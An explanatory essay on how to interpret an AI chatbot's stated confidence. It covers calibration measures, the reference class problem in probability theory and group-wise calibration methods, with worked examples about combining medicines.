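# What "90% confident" refers to when an AI system says it

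## The possible meanings of a stated 90%

A confidence level is a number that a system gives as an estimate of how likely its own output is to be correct. Before chatbots existed, weather services were already giving a percentage for rain, and programs that sort images into categories were giving a score with each category they chose. Developers now also obtain confidence levels from language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write a reply one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. But a reader who sees "90% confident" under a reply often can't tell what the 90% refers to.

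Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether they can take a painkiller with a tablet for high blood pressure. The chatbot says they can, and explains what each medicine does, how many hours to leave between them, which side effects to watch for and who should ask a doctor first. The reply contains ten claims, meaning statements that can each be true or false on their own, and ends with "90% confident". This could mean at least six things, and each could give the user something different to rely on.

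- The chance that this whole answer is right is 90%. The user then faces one chance in ten that the advice about these two medicines contains a mistake.
- Nine of the ten claims are right. Here a mistake is certain, and the user does not know where it sits. It could be in the number of hours, or in the verdict that the combination is safe.
- Of the chatbot's answers to similar questions, nine in ten of those marked 90% are right. The user gets a success rate for questions about combining medicines, and can lean on it as far as their own question is a typical one.
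- Of the answers in some test set, nine in ten of those marked 90% are right. A test set is a fixed collection of questions whose correct answers the testers already know. The user gets a success rate again, but for a collection that may consist mostly of geography and arithmetic.
- The chatbot would give the same answer nine times in ten if the user kept asking. The user learns that the answer is stable, which a false answer can be as well.
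- The answer resembles text in the training data, the large body of writing from which the model learned. The user learns that people tend to write this sort of thing after this sort of question, and has to hope that those people knew about medicines.

These readings can contradict each other. If exactly nine of the ten claims are right, the answer contains an error, so by a strict standard the chance that the whole answer is right is zero.

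### The target event and the reference class

A stated 90% can have different meanings because it leaves out two pieces of information. One is the target event, the event the probability applies to, such as "the whole answer is correct" or "this claim is correct". The other is the reference class, the set of cases used to calculate the percentage, such as "all the questions about medicines that this system has answered".

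A similar division appears in the theory of probability. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, which takes a simplified description of the situation, *x*, and an event, *A*, and returns a number, *p*(*x*, *A*). For a rain forecast, *x* is a set of measurements such as temperature and air pressure, and *A* is "rain". The forecaster has to choose which measurements to use, and somebody has to decide how much water counts as rain and over what area. In the example of the two medicines, *x* might be "a question about combining medicines" or merely "a question", and all the cases that fit the chosen description make up a reference class. *A* might be "no false statement anywhere" or "the right verdict on safety".

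| Reading of "90%" | Target event | Reference class |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | This answer is correct | None stated |
| Share of claims | A claim in this answer is correct | The ten claims of this answer |
| Similar questions | An answer is correct | Answers marked 90% to questions of the same kind |
| Test set | An answer is correct | Answers marked 90% in the test set |
| Repetition | A new answer agrees in meaning with this one | Repeated answers to the same question |
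| Training text | These words follow this question | The writing from which the model learned |

The similar-questions and test-set readings have the same target event and differ only in the reference class, but one can hold when the other fails. Suppose testers collect 1,000 answers marked 90% and find 900 of them right, so the test-set reading holds exactly. If 100 of the 1,000 concern combinations of medicines, and only 70 of those are right, the similar-questions reading fails for the person holding the two packets. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, take the similar-questions rate to be what a user wants in practice: the chance of a correct answer among "similar" question-and-answer pairs with the same stated confidence, such as pairs on the same topic. Anyone who uses this reading has to choose what counts as similar.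 The painkiller question could be grouped with questions about medicines, about painkillers, about this particular pair of medicines or about patients of a certain age, and the success rate may differ in each group. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

The whole-answer reading avoids the choice of reference class because it has none. It treats the percentage as a single-event probability, which can be understood as a credence, or degree of belief in one proposition, much as a pharmacist might be 90% sure of a piece of advice. It is unclear whether this applies to a chatbot. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it at least plausible that language models have credences but consider the current evidence inconclusive.

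Scoring each claim instead of the whole answer changes both the target event and the reference class. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) describes a single score for each response as too coarse-grained and evaluates the confidence of each claim instead. A hundred replies like the one about the two medicines would give a hundred verdicts on whole answers or a thousand on claims, and a system could easily be right 90% of the time by one count and much less often by the other.

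The meaning of "correct" is also less settled than it looks. A multiple-choice question has one right option. For open-ended text, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that it is not straightforward to define either "the prediction" or its confidence, and that marking a long reply simply right or wrong loses important nuances. Some text cannot be marked this way, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) excludes subjective advice, creative writing and claims whose truth changes over time from its tests of factuality. If the chatbot had added that the tablet is easiest to remember at breakfast, that claim would be hard to mark as right or wrong.

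The target events in the repetition and training-text readings do not involve correctness. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a biased coin to show how they differ from the true odds. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model that has learned only to continue text as people write it will give "heads" a probability that matches how often people write the word in that context, which may be well above 60% if writers favour it. A model built to predict the next toss correctly as often as possible should always produce "heads", since any other policy is right less often, so its probability of producing "heads" and the agreement among its repeated answers are both 100%. A model that accurately states the odds as part of its answer will give 60%. Each number is correct for its own target event, but a user who saw only one of them next to the word "heads" could not tell which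 it was.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency: of the answers marked 90%, 90% are right, of those marked 60%, 60% are right, and so on. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the condition for programs that sort inputs into categories, and it carries over to a chatbot's answers as

P(correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1.

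The vertical bar means "given that". Guo and colleagues illustrate calibration with 100 predictions, each at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) uses ten predictions at 0.7. The model is calibrated at that level if seven are correct, but not if only four are. Full calibration requires confidence to match accuracy at every level.

Only a set of answers can be calibrated. The answer about the two medicines will turn out right or wrong, and as Manggala and colleagues point out, one answer alone cannot show whether its confidence was well calibrated. Höltgen calls predictions calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur. The stated confidences of ten answers marked 90% add up to nine, so a calibrated system gets nine of them right. The user learns how many right answers to expect but not which ones, and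 the system is still calibrated if its one wrong answer is the one about the medicines.

The P in the formula is a probability over some pool of questions, the reference class, and a system can satisfy the condition on one pool and violate it on another. Average calibration is calibration over all the questions pooled together. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) contrasts this with a stricter notion, called group calibration here, which requires calibration within each named group. The paper is about risk scores for people, but the same contrast applies to kinds of question. Average calibration supports the test-set reading if the pool is the test set, while the similar-questions reading needs calibration within the group of similar questions.

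Accuracy is separate from calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and gets 70% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which answers are wrong. If a company announces that its chatbot is 90% accurate, it is giving the success rate across all answers, including those the chatbot marked 50%, not the rate among answers marked 90%.

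### Checking a hundred answers

In a hypothetical example of this check, testers ask a chatbot 100 questions about medicines, and it states its confidence in each answer as 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. A pharmacist then judges each answer right or wrong.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |
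| 70% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 5 points |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |
| All | 100 | 69 | 69% | |

A reliability diagram plots this table, with stated confidence along the bottom and observed frequency up the side. A calibrated system has all its points on the diagonal. Here the 50% point lies on the diagonal. The 30% and 70% points lie above it, so the chatbot was underconfident at those levels, and the 90% point lies below it, so the chatbot was overconfident there. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents. Here the 90% point represents half of the test but looks the same as the 30% point, which represents a tenth.

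Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the table into one number. It is the average gap, with each row weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in row *m* and *N* is the total. The vertical lines mean that the size of the gap counts and its direction does not. The rows contribute 0.1 × 10, 0.2 × 0, 0.2 × 5 and 0.5 × 10, which makes 7 percentage points, usually written as 0.07. A perfectly calibrated system scores 0. The figure is an average over levels, so it does not give the error at the level a user happens to see: in this test an answer marked 90% had an 80% success rate, a gap of 10 points. Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any row, as the measure for high-risk uses, and here that is 10 points too.

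Real systems produce figures such as 87% and 93%, so testers group the answers into ranges of confidence, called bins, and compare the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy. The calibration error depends on the grouping. If all 100 answers go into a single bin, the average stated confidence is 72% and the accuracy is 69%. The calibration error then falls from 7 points to 3, because overconfidence in some of the original bins partly cancels underconfidence in others.

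Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that a system can push its calibration error towards zero by stating its overall accuracy every time. A chatbot that printed 69% under each of these answers would have a calibration error of 0, but the user with the two medicines would see only its overall accuracy, presented as confidence in each answer. The Brier score does better on this point. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. The chatbot in the table scores 0.198, and one that always prints 69% scores 0.214, even though the chatbot in the table has the larger calibration error.

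A hundred answers is also a small test. If four of ten answers marked 30% are right instead of three, that is weak evidence for or against good calibration. Höltgen illustrates how many answers are needed, using the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. If that difference is 20 points over a large pool of questions, at most about 0.4% of possible 500-question samples would show a difference below 5 points.

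### Where the number comes from

Developers have three common ways to produce the percentage. They can take it from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. They can ask the model the same question repeatedly and take the share of replies that agree in meaning with the displayed answer, which is called sampling agreement. Or they can ask the model to state its confidence in its text, which is called verbalised confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) mentions two versions of verbalised confidence, a probability given with the answer and a rating of an answer already proposed.

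How a developer obtains the number does not determine how closely it matches the rate of correct answers. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), for example, notes that consistency across replies does not guarantee correctness. The check in the table works for any of the three, because it requires only a confidence score for each answer and a verdict on whether the answer is correct. If the 90% under the advice about the two medicines is a sampling agreement, it can be read only as a repetition rate until someone has counted how often answers with that score are right.

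## The reference class problem in the theory of probability

Statisticians and philosophers encountered the reference class problem in insurance tables and weather forecasts long before chatbots existed. The problem is that a single case belongs to many classes, and nothing about the case determines which one is right.

### Venn, Reichenbach and the narrowest class

The English logician John Venn set out the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (second edition, 1876). He considered how likely John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis), was to live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to the classes of Englishmen, fifty-year-olds and people with consumption, and each class has its own survival rate. His job, where he lives and countless other properties each put him in a further class.

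The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the problem its name. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949) he wrote that anyone who wants the probability of a single future event must first place the event in a suitable reference class, and that different classes will give different probabilities. Thorn explains in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that philosophers take from Reichenbach the rule of using the most specific class for which reliable and fairly precise statistics exist. An insurer with good figures for consumptive Englishmen of fifty should use those rather than the figures for all Englishmen, because the wider figures combine men with and without Smith's illness.

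*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) cites the standard meteorological interpretation, in which a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means that rain follows in three out of ten cases when the weather is like today's, although the public interprets the figure in many other ways. The reference class is "days like today", and the forecaster has to decide what makes two days alike.

### The medicine question

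Suppose a parent asks the chatbot whether their nine-year-old daughter, who takes a tablet for high blood pressure, can also take a painkiller. The chatbot marks its answer 90%. Testers have already checked 1,000 of its answers to medical questions, all marked 90%. The figures below are invented.

| Class of questions | Answers marked 90% | Right | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical questions | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
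| Combining medicines | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Children | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Combining medicines for children | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| This pair of medicines for a nine-year-old | 0 | none | none |

The parent's question belongs to all five classes, and the rates in the three largest run from 70% to 95%.

Reichenbach's rule excludes the top row, because there are narrower classes with plenty of data. But it cannot choose between the class about combining medicines and the class about children, which overlap without either containing the other. Reichenbach thought the only option in such a case was to gather more information about the overlap. Here the overlap contains only five answers, so one more error would have lowered its rate of correct answers from 80% to 60%.

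Narrowing the class further makes the shortage worse. The bottom row is empty, even though it leaves out the girl's weight and the dose. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes the same trade-off for a life insurer estimating whether a customer called Alice will die within a year. If the insurer counts only people identical to Alice in every way, the class is empty. If it includes people who differ from her, it has to choose which differences to allow, and different choices give different death rates. Taken literally, the narrowest class contains only the case in question, so its frequency is either 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which until the outcome is in.

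Good statistics on two overlapping classes do not determine the rate in their overlap. Suppose the testers had never looked separately at the five answers about combining medicines for children. The class about combining medicines contains 60 wrong answers and the class about children contains 5. All five answers in the overlap could be wrong, or all five could be right, and the rates for the two larger classes would be the same.

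Roth and Tolbert illustrate crossing classes with a puzzle from the philosophy of law. Only 10 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo paid to get in. Ten of the 1,000 were Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three were Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred is the only person who was both. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% if he is classed as a member of the crowd, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. With these particular counts, we can deduce that Alfred paid. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must have been both a scout and a Canadian. If eleven people had paid, the counts would not determine whether Alfred was one of them.

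Thorn disagrees with Reichenbach that no conclusion is possible without data on the overlap, and proposes a formula for combining the two rates, *r*₁ and *r*₂:

*r* = *r*₁*r*₂ / (*r*₁*r*₂ + (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂))

In Thorn's example, Robert lives in an apartment building where 60% of residents in south-facing apartments own a car and 40% of residents on the third floor do. Robert is in both groups. Thorn forms all pairs of one south-facing resident and one third-floor resident, and keeps only the pairs in which both own a car or neither does. Both own a car in half of these pairs, so the probability that Robert owns a car is 50%. The pair of Robert with himself belongs to this set. Thorn argues that the set is more specific than either original class, so the narrowest-class rule supports using it.

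The formula gives a sensible answer for Robert and a doubtful one for the parent. It combines rates of 70% and 95% into 98%, because any two rates above 50% produce a result higher than both. But the chatbot's medical answers at this level are right 90% of the time, so a rate of 70% should lower the estimate. A different calculation starts from the 90% and assumes that, among right answers and among wrong answers, whether a question is about combining medicines is unrelated to whether it is about children. It yields 83%. The two calculations differ by 15 points for the same question because they make different assumptions about answers that nobody has checked.

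### Whether other kinds of probability escape

Reichenbach identified probability with frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability also have their own versions of the reference class problem.

The classical interpretation defines probability as the number of favourable outcomes divided by the number of equally possible ones, so it depends on how one lists the outcomes. In Dawid's example of two coins, if the list is "no heads, one head, two heads", the probability of exactly one head is a third. If the list distinguishes the coins, it has four outcomes and the probability is a half. The logical interpretation takes probability to be the degree to which evidence supports a statement, so it depends on which evidence one includes. The propensity interpretation takes probability to be a tendency in the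 physical set-up, like the tendency of arsenic to kill, and one still has to choose which features belong to the set-up.

Hájek treats credences in the same way. Some theories require a person's credences to match known frequencies, so the person has to know which frequencies to use. Other theories require only that the credences be consistent with one another. These theories avoid the problem, but Hájek calls them "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why credences should guide decisions.

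Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. Smith has one probability of surviving given that he is an Englishman and another given that he has consumption, and there is no further fact about which is *the* probability. Höltgen's notation *p*(*x*, *A*) in the previous section has the same structure, since it always includes a description *x*. Hájek thinks this dissolves the question of what the true probability is, but he concedes that it does not tell anyone which condition to use when they have to act.

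Bayesians, who interpret probabilities as credences, reply to the argument as a whole by saying that a credence can have a meaning without a reference class. On Dawid's account, a forecaster's 40% for rain tomorrow describes the odds at which that forecaster would bet on it. Similarly, a pharmacist can be 90% sure that two medicines are safe together without having counted any cases, and can still explain what the 90% means.

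This reply works for the pharmacist, who has the belief and the evidence behind it. It helps much less in deciding how far to trust somebody else's credence. Dawid describes one situation in which a person should simply adopt another's credence, which is when the other person started with exactly the same probabilities and has since observed more. Her credence then reflects everything she has seen. Combining the credences of several such experts is far from straightforward, even if the numbers are identical. If two pharmacists are each 90% sure because they read the same leaflet, the second's opinion adds nothing to the first's, but if they have independent evidence, a person who hears both may have reason to be more than 90% sure.

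The parent cannot establish that the chatbot started from the parent's own beliefs, and it is unclear whether a chatbot has beliefs at all. The parent needs their own credence that the answer is right, given that the chatbot displays 90%. Probability theory does not force anyone to base this credence on a count of past right and wrong answers, and a parent who can judge the pharmacology may not need the percentage. But a parent who cannot judge it has little else to go on than the chatbot's record when it displays 90%, and then has to choose between its record on medical questions, on combining medicines and on children.

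A similar disagreement has arisen in medicine. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors should interpret probabilities as credences about individual patients, partly to avoid reference class problems. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that the main difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should constrain the credence, and that this leads back to the choice of class. This seems right for an AI system's displayed confidence too, because calling the 90% a credence explains what kind of probability it is but doesn't give the user a reason to share it.

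### Whether one case has a probability of its own

One might object that the parent's question has a true probability, which the classes only roughly estimate. Dawid examines this idea by asking for the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next twelve months. The usual method is to use the death rate among people who match Sam in age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise. Dawid accepts that this figure can be extremely helpful, but he hesitates to call it Sam's own risk, because it changes with the list of characteristics and may ignore other things that are known about Sam.

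People often apply a group's risk to an individual without noticing. Dawid quotes the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure appears to come from a genetics company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. The website's figure is an upper limit on the risk for a group.

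More data would not necessarily produce a single answer. In another of Dawid's examples, a student, Karl, is about to sit a statistics examination. One could measure his risk of failing by how often he fails other examinations, or by how often other students fail statistics. Even with unlimited records, the two rates would typically differ. Each rate is a reasonable measure for someone who has only the records behind it, but neither uses all the records.

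Dawid uses "deep" risk for the value at which the frequency might settle as one adds more and more detail about Sam. He finds little evidence that it would settle, and evidence is hard to collect because the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left. Another difficulty is that enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air might make a coin toss perfectly predictable, so that the probability of heads would be 0 or 1. Dawid has some sympathy for the view that a sensible, less extreme level of detail would give a stable value in between, but he considers that account very vague.

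The point is stronger for a chatbot's answer than for a coin about to be tossed, because an answer that can be right or wrong is already one or the other when it appears. Complete information would replace the 90% with 0% or 100%, so a figure in between can only reflect the information about the answer available to a person or scoring method.

### Two calibrated forecasters who always disagree

Dawid then takes individual probabilities as given, rather than deriving them from a group, and asks how they must relate to actual outcomes. Calibration is the obvious requirement, but many different sets of probabilities can satisfy it.

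Suppose it rains every other day. One forecaster ignores the weather and always announces a 50% chance of rain. Another always knows the next day's weather and announces 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one. Both are perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half of the days given 50%, all of the days given 100% and none of the days given 0%. Yet their forecasts differ by 50 percentage points every day. The Brier score separates them, giving the first forecaster 0.25 and the second 0.

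If a calibrated forecaster says "50%" for tomorrow, another forecaster could give a different figure and also be calibrated. The same is true when a calibrated chatbot says it is 90% confident. Another system could give 100% to the nine in ten answers that are right and 0% to the one that is wrong, and also be calibrated.

Dawid makes the test harder by checking calibration on subsets of days. If rain falls every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% fails when only alternate days are checked, because it rains on all of those days or on none. The test can also use any set of days picked out by information the forecaster had at the time, such as Tuesdays that followed two wet days. Group calibration is a practical version of this test, limited to named kinds of question.

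The strictest version of the test requires forecasters to stay calibrated on every set of days that can be picked out using their information. If two forecasters with the same information both pass, the difference between their forecasts must shrink towards zero as the days go on. Calibration then almost determines the individual numbers, but only relative to the information and only in the long run. The two forecasters can still disagree substantially over any finite period, and Dawid notes that the correct values are typically impossible to compute.

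He gives a simple example in which they can be computed. A tool for predicting violence sorts offenders into nine categories, and the forecaster knows only each offender's category. The only forecast that passes the test is the reoffending rate in the offender's category. By the same reasoning, 90% is the right figure for the parent's question if all anyone knows about it is that it is medical. Once someone knows it is about combining medicines, 90% is no longer good enough.

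### Finding and reducing disagreements

Long-run agreement does little to help a hospital or developer that has two conflicting forecasts today. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) show in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that two parties who agree on the data need only a limited amount of it to remove most such conflicts between their models. A model here is any method that assigns a probability to each case.

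1. Collect the cases on which the models differ by more than a chosen margin ε, such as 5 points.
2. Separate the cases where model A gives the higher figure from those where model B does, and pick a group that is large enough to measure.
3. Count how often the event really happened in that group. The models' average forecasts for the group are more than ε apart, so at least one of them must miss the observed frequency by more than ε/2.
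4. Shift that model's forecasts for the group so that their average matches the observed frequency.
5. Repeat until the models differ by more than ε on only a small share of cases.

In the rain example, one forecaster always says 50% and the other has a crystal ball. It rains on every day when the crystal-ball forecaster gives the higher figure, so the 50% forecasts for those days rise to 100%. This cuts the first forecaster's Brier score from 0.25 to 0.125. A second correction lowers the 50% forecasts for the dry days to 0%, which brings the score down to 0 and makes the two forecasters' forecasts identical.

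The procedure has to stop because every correction improves a model by a minimum amount. Suppose the models differ by more than ε on a share α of all cases. One of the two groups then holds at least α/2 of all cases, and one model is off by at least ε/2 there. The correction lowers its Brier score by the size of the group times the square of the error, which is at least (α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8. A Brier score cannot fall below 0, so the number of corrections is limited. Roth and Tolbert estimate that two models with starting Brier scores of at most 0.1 would need about 800 rounds and at most 34,000 data points to agree within 5 points on 95% of cases. The number of data points does not grow with the amount of detail recorded about each case.

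A developer could apply this procedure to two ways of scoring the same chatbot answers. Suppose that 200 answers have a verbalised confidence of 90% and a sampling agreement of 60%, and that 170 of them (85%) are right. The sampling agreement is further off, so the developer raises it to 85%. The two scores are then within 5 points of each other, so the procedure stops and leaves the verbalised confidence 5 points too high.

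Roth and colleagues say explicitly that their procedure guarantees agreement, not truth. They compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with a world in which God chose the rainy days at random before time began, so that every day's probability was always 0 or 1. A record of dates and rain looks the same in both worlds. Someone who believes in 50% has to give it up on meeting a forecaster who does better on new days, but until then the data give no reason to. If both of the developer's scores were 90% for every medical question, they would agree perfectly, and this procedure would never uncover the 70% rate for combining medicines.

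Roth and colleagues imagine two models that agree to within one point on 99% of people, and a man called Kasey who is in the remaining 1%. They can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. They can promise only that few people are in his position, so it is practical to treat those people differently, for example by referring them to a panel of experts or using whichever forecast is more favourable to them. A chatbot developer could do something similar when two confidence scores for an answer still conflict, by sending the parent to a pharmacist or displaying the lower score.

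## Whether 90% holds for each kind of question

A chatbot's measured calibration depends on which questions testers ask. Suppose a system marks every answer 90%, and is right on 95% of geography questions and 70% of medical questions. Testers who ask 80 geography questions and 20 medical ones can expect 76 right answers in geography and 14 in medicine, or 90 out of 100, so the system will appear perfectly calibrated. Testers who ask 50 of each can expect 82.5 right answers out of 100, and they will call the same system overconfident.

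| Geography questions | Medical questions | Success rate of answers marked 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 82.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 75% |
| 0% | 100% | 70% |

Average calibration therefore describes a system together with a mix of questions. In general, the success rate of answers marked 90% is a weighted average:

P(correct | stated confidence = 90%) = Σ *w*ₖ × *r*ₖ

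where *r*ₖ is the success rate of class *k* among answers marked 90%, and *w*ₖ is that class's share of the answers marked 90%. The weights are shares of the marked answers, not of all questions. If a system gave 90% to 80% of its geography answers but to only 20% of its medical answers, a test with equal numbers of both would still produce an 80/20 mix at the 90% level. The system would look calibrated, and a person with a medical question would still face a 70% success rate.

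If every *r*ₖ is 90%, the average is 90% whatever the weights are. The converse also holds, because some mixes contain only one class, such as medical questions. So a system is calibrated within each class exactly when it is calibrated on every mix of those classes.

### From a benchmark to a user's question

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for comparing systems. Its creators choose the mix of questions, and users ask different questions in different proportions. For this reason, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls calibration "distribution-relative" and says that a system with a low calibration error on a benchmark may be badly miscalibrated on any one topic or level of difficulty within it.

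One partial remedy is to calculate the calibration error for each subject and then average the results. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) does this because easy subjects, where models do well, would otherwise dominate the total and hide poor calibration in harder ones. In the example, the pooled error on the 80/20 mix is 0, but the errors by subject are 5 points for geography and 20 for medicine, which average 12.5. This average doesn't depend on how many questions of each kind the testers asked, but it still understates the medical user's gap of 20 points.

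A developer who knows what users ask can also reweight the test. To predict the result on the 50/50 mix from the 80/20 test, they count each geography answer 0.625 times and each medical answer 2.5 times, and get 82.5%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives the two assumptions behind this correction. The success rate for each kind of question must be the same in the test as in users' questions, and the test must include every kind of question that users ask. If users start asking about law and the test had no legal questions, reweighting can't correct the estimate.

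Recent measurements suggest that calibration on one kind of question often fails to carry over to another, although some methods carry over much better than others. Changing the language alone can make a model miscalibrated. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a large comparison across languages, found that LLaMA3 was calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. Checking LLaMA3's percentages on English questions would therefore reveal little about what they mean in other languages.

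Changing the source of the questions can also undo a correction. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fits corrections on one set of questions and tests them on another, and notes that this change voids the method's statistical guarantee. When the language changed, the calibration error was 0.14 for the models' raw token probabilities and 0.08 for the proposed method. A variant that relied on token probabilities did well when the calibration and test questions came from the same source, but it did worse than the uncorrected token probabilities when calibrated on one collection of mathematics problems and tested on another. Most lists of topics would put both collections under "mathematics."

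Other researchers train the model itself to give better confidence levels, then test it on unfamiliar material. *CALIBER* (2026) trains on mathematics and tests on three sets of science and general-knowledge questions. The training improved calibration on the new questions, but the paper says calibration there "remains challenging". In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), confidence estimates also learned from mathematics stayed well calibrated on factual questions, and their lead over rival methods grew after the change of subject. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trained and tested on different sets of factual questions, keeping the answer format constant so that only the questions changed. The best method had an average calibration error of 0.067, against 0.085 for models with standard training on human preferences. Another common technique had errors of up to 1.0,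 the worst possible.

Each of these papers compares its own method with alternatives, so the size of that method's lead should be read with some caution. The papers also test transfer from one benchmark to another, and real users' questions could differ from a benchmark by more or less than two benchmarks differ from each other.

Correcting a system's confidence can make its calibration worse. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested this on image classifiers. Corrections fitted on ordinary images helped when the new images were mildly distorted, but when the distortion was severe, some models were worse calibrated than before correction. The same could happen to a chatbot. If a developer lowers every 90% to 80% after a test full of hard questions, the chatbot will be underconfident on easy ones.

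### Calibration within groups

Manggala and colleagues define a form of group calibration that they call QA-calibration (for "question and answer"):

P(correct | stated confidence = *p*, group = *s*) = *p*, for every *p* and every group *s*.

A fixed rule, β, assigns each question-answer pair to exactly one group. If β assigns all pairs to the same group, the condition is the same as average calibration.

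Their example has four equally common question-and-answer pairs, all with a stated confidence of 0.8.

| Group | Chance that each answer is correct | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Second | 0.9 and 1.0 | 0.95 |

The average over all four is 0.8, so the system is perfectly calibrated on average. Someone who asks only questions from the first group gets right answers 65% of the time, compared with 95% for the second group. The QA-calibration error is the average gap between confidence and success rate after separating the groups. Here it is 0.15, while the ordinary calibration error is 0. The geography and medicine system has a QA-calibration error of 0.08 on the 80/20 mix.

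The difficult step is choosing β. Manggala and colleagues use embeddings instead of writing a list of topics. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. A small model called DistilBERT turns each question and answer into 768 numbers. A kd-tree then splits the collection in two according to one of these numbers, splits each half according to another, and continues to a chosen depth. A tree of depth 3 gives up to eight groups, and a tree of depth 0 leaves the collection whole.

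The method that corrects the confidence levels, QA binning, has four steps.

1. Collect answers that someone has already marked right or wrong, and sort them into the groups.
2. Within each group, order the answers by the confidence that the model stated, and cut the list into bins of roughly equal size. Each bin must contain a minimum number of answers, 50 by default.
3. Calculate the share of right answers in each bin.
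4. For a new answer, find its group and its bin, and display the bin's share of right answers instead of the model's own figure. If the answer falls outside all the groups, use bins made from the whole collection.

Suppose one group holds 200 medical answers, sorted by the model's stated confidence into four bins of 50. If 35 of the answers in the top bin are right, the next medical answer that the model marks 90% will be shown as 70%. A geography answer that the model also marks 90% could be shown as 95%.

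Small groups make the shares in step 3 unreliable. A second version of the method therefore begins with a regression, a fitted formula that predicts how likely an answer is to be right from its group and stated confidence. The regression estimates a separate correction for each group, but pulls the correction for a group with little data towards the average for all groups. The binning then uses these predictions in place of the right-or-wrong verdicts. This relaxes the narrowest-class rule, because the estimate for a class depends mostly on its own data only when there is plenty of it, and otherwise depends more on data from the other classes.

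Manggala and colleagues tested both versions with two open models, Mistral and Gemma, on five benchmarks of 4,835 to 20,320 questions each. They asked the models to state their confidence as a number or a phrase, and used a third model to judge whether each answer matched the reference answer. The table gives the QA-calibration errors for Mistral when it stated a number. Platt scaling, the comparison method, fits a single correction curve for all questions.

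| Benchmark | No correction | Platt scaling | Best grouped method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.639 | 0.258 | 0.149 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.451 | 0.228 | 0.182 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.380 | 0.270 | 0.180 |

The grouped methods generally had the lowest errors across the five benchmarks, partly because, as the paper acknowledges, they minimise the same error that the test measures. More surprisingly, when Mistral stated its confidence as a phrase, ordinary binning, which ignores the groups, raised the QA-calibration error from 0.366 to 0.457 on SciQ and from 0.326 to 0.432 on TriviaQA. So a correction aimed at the average can make the percentages less accurate within groups.

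The remaining gaps of 15 to 18 points are still large enough that answers shown with 90% confidence could easily have a success rate in the seventies. Some of this may be noise, since the test used only a tenth of each benchmark, and dividing about 1,100 answers among many groups and bins leaves few in each.

The result is also hard to explain to users because the kd-tree's groups have no names. A developer could truthfully tell the parent from the previous section that 90% is the success rate for answers in the same group as the one they got, but the parent wouldn't know whether that group was about children, painkillers or something else.

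### Classes that overlap

QA-calibration assigns each question to one group, but the parent's question belongs with both questions about combining medicines and questions about children. Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, point out that calibrating each group separately doesn't work if a question can belong to several. The parent would again face two rates, 70% and 95%, with no rule for choosing between them.

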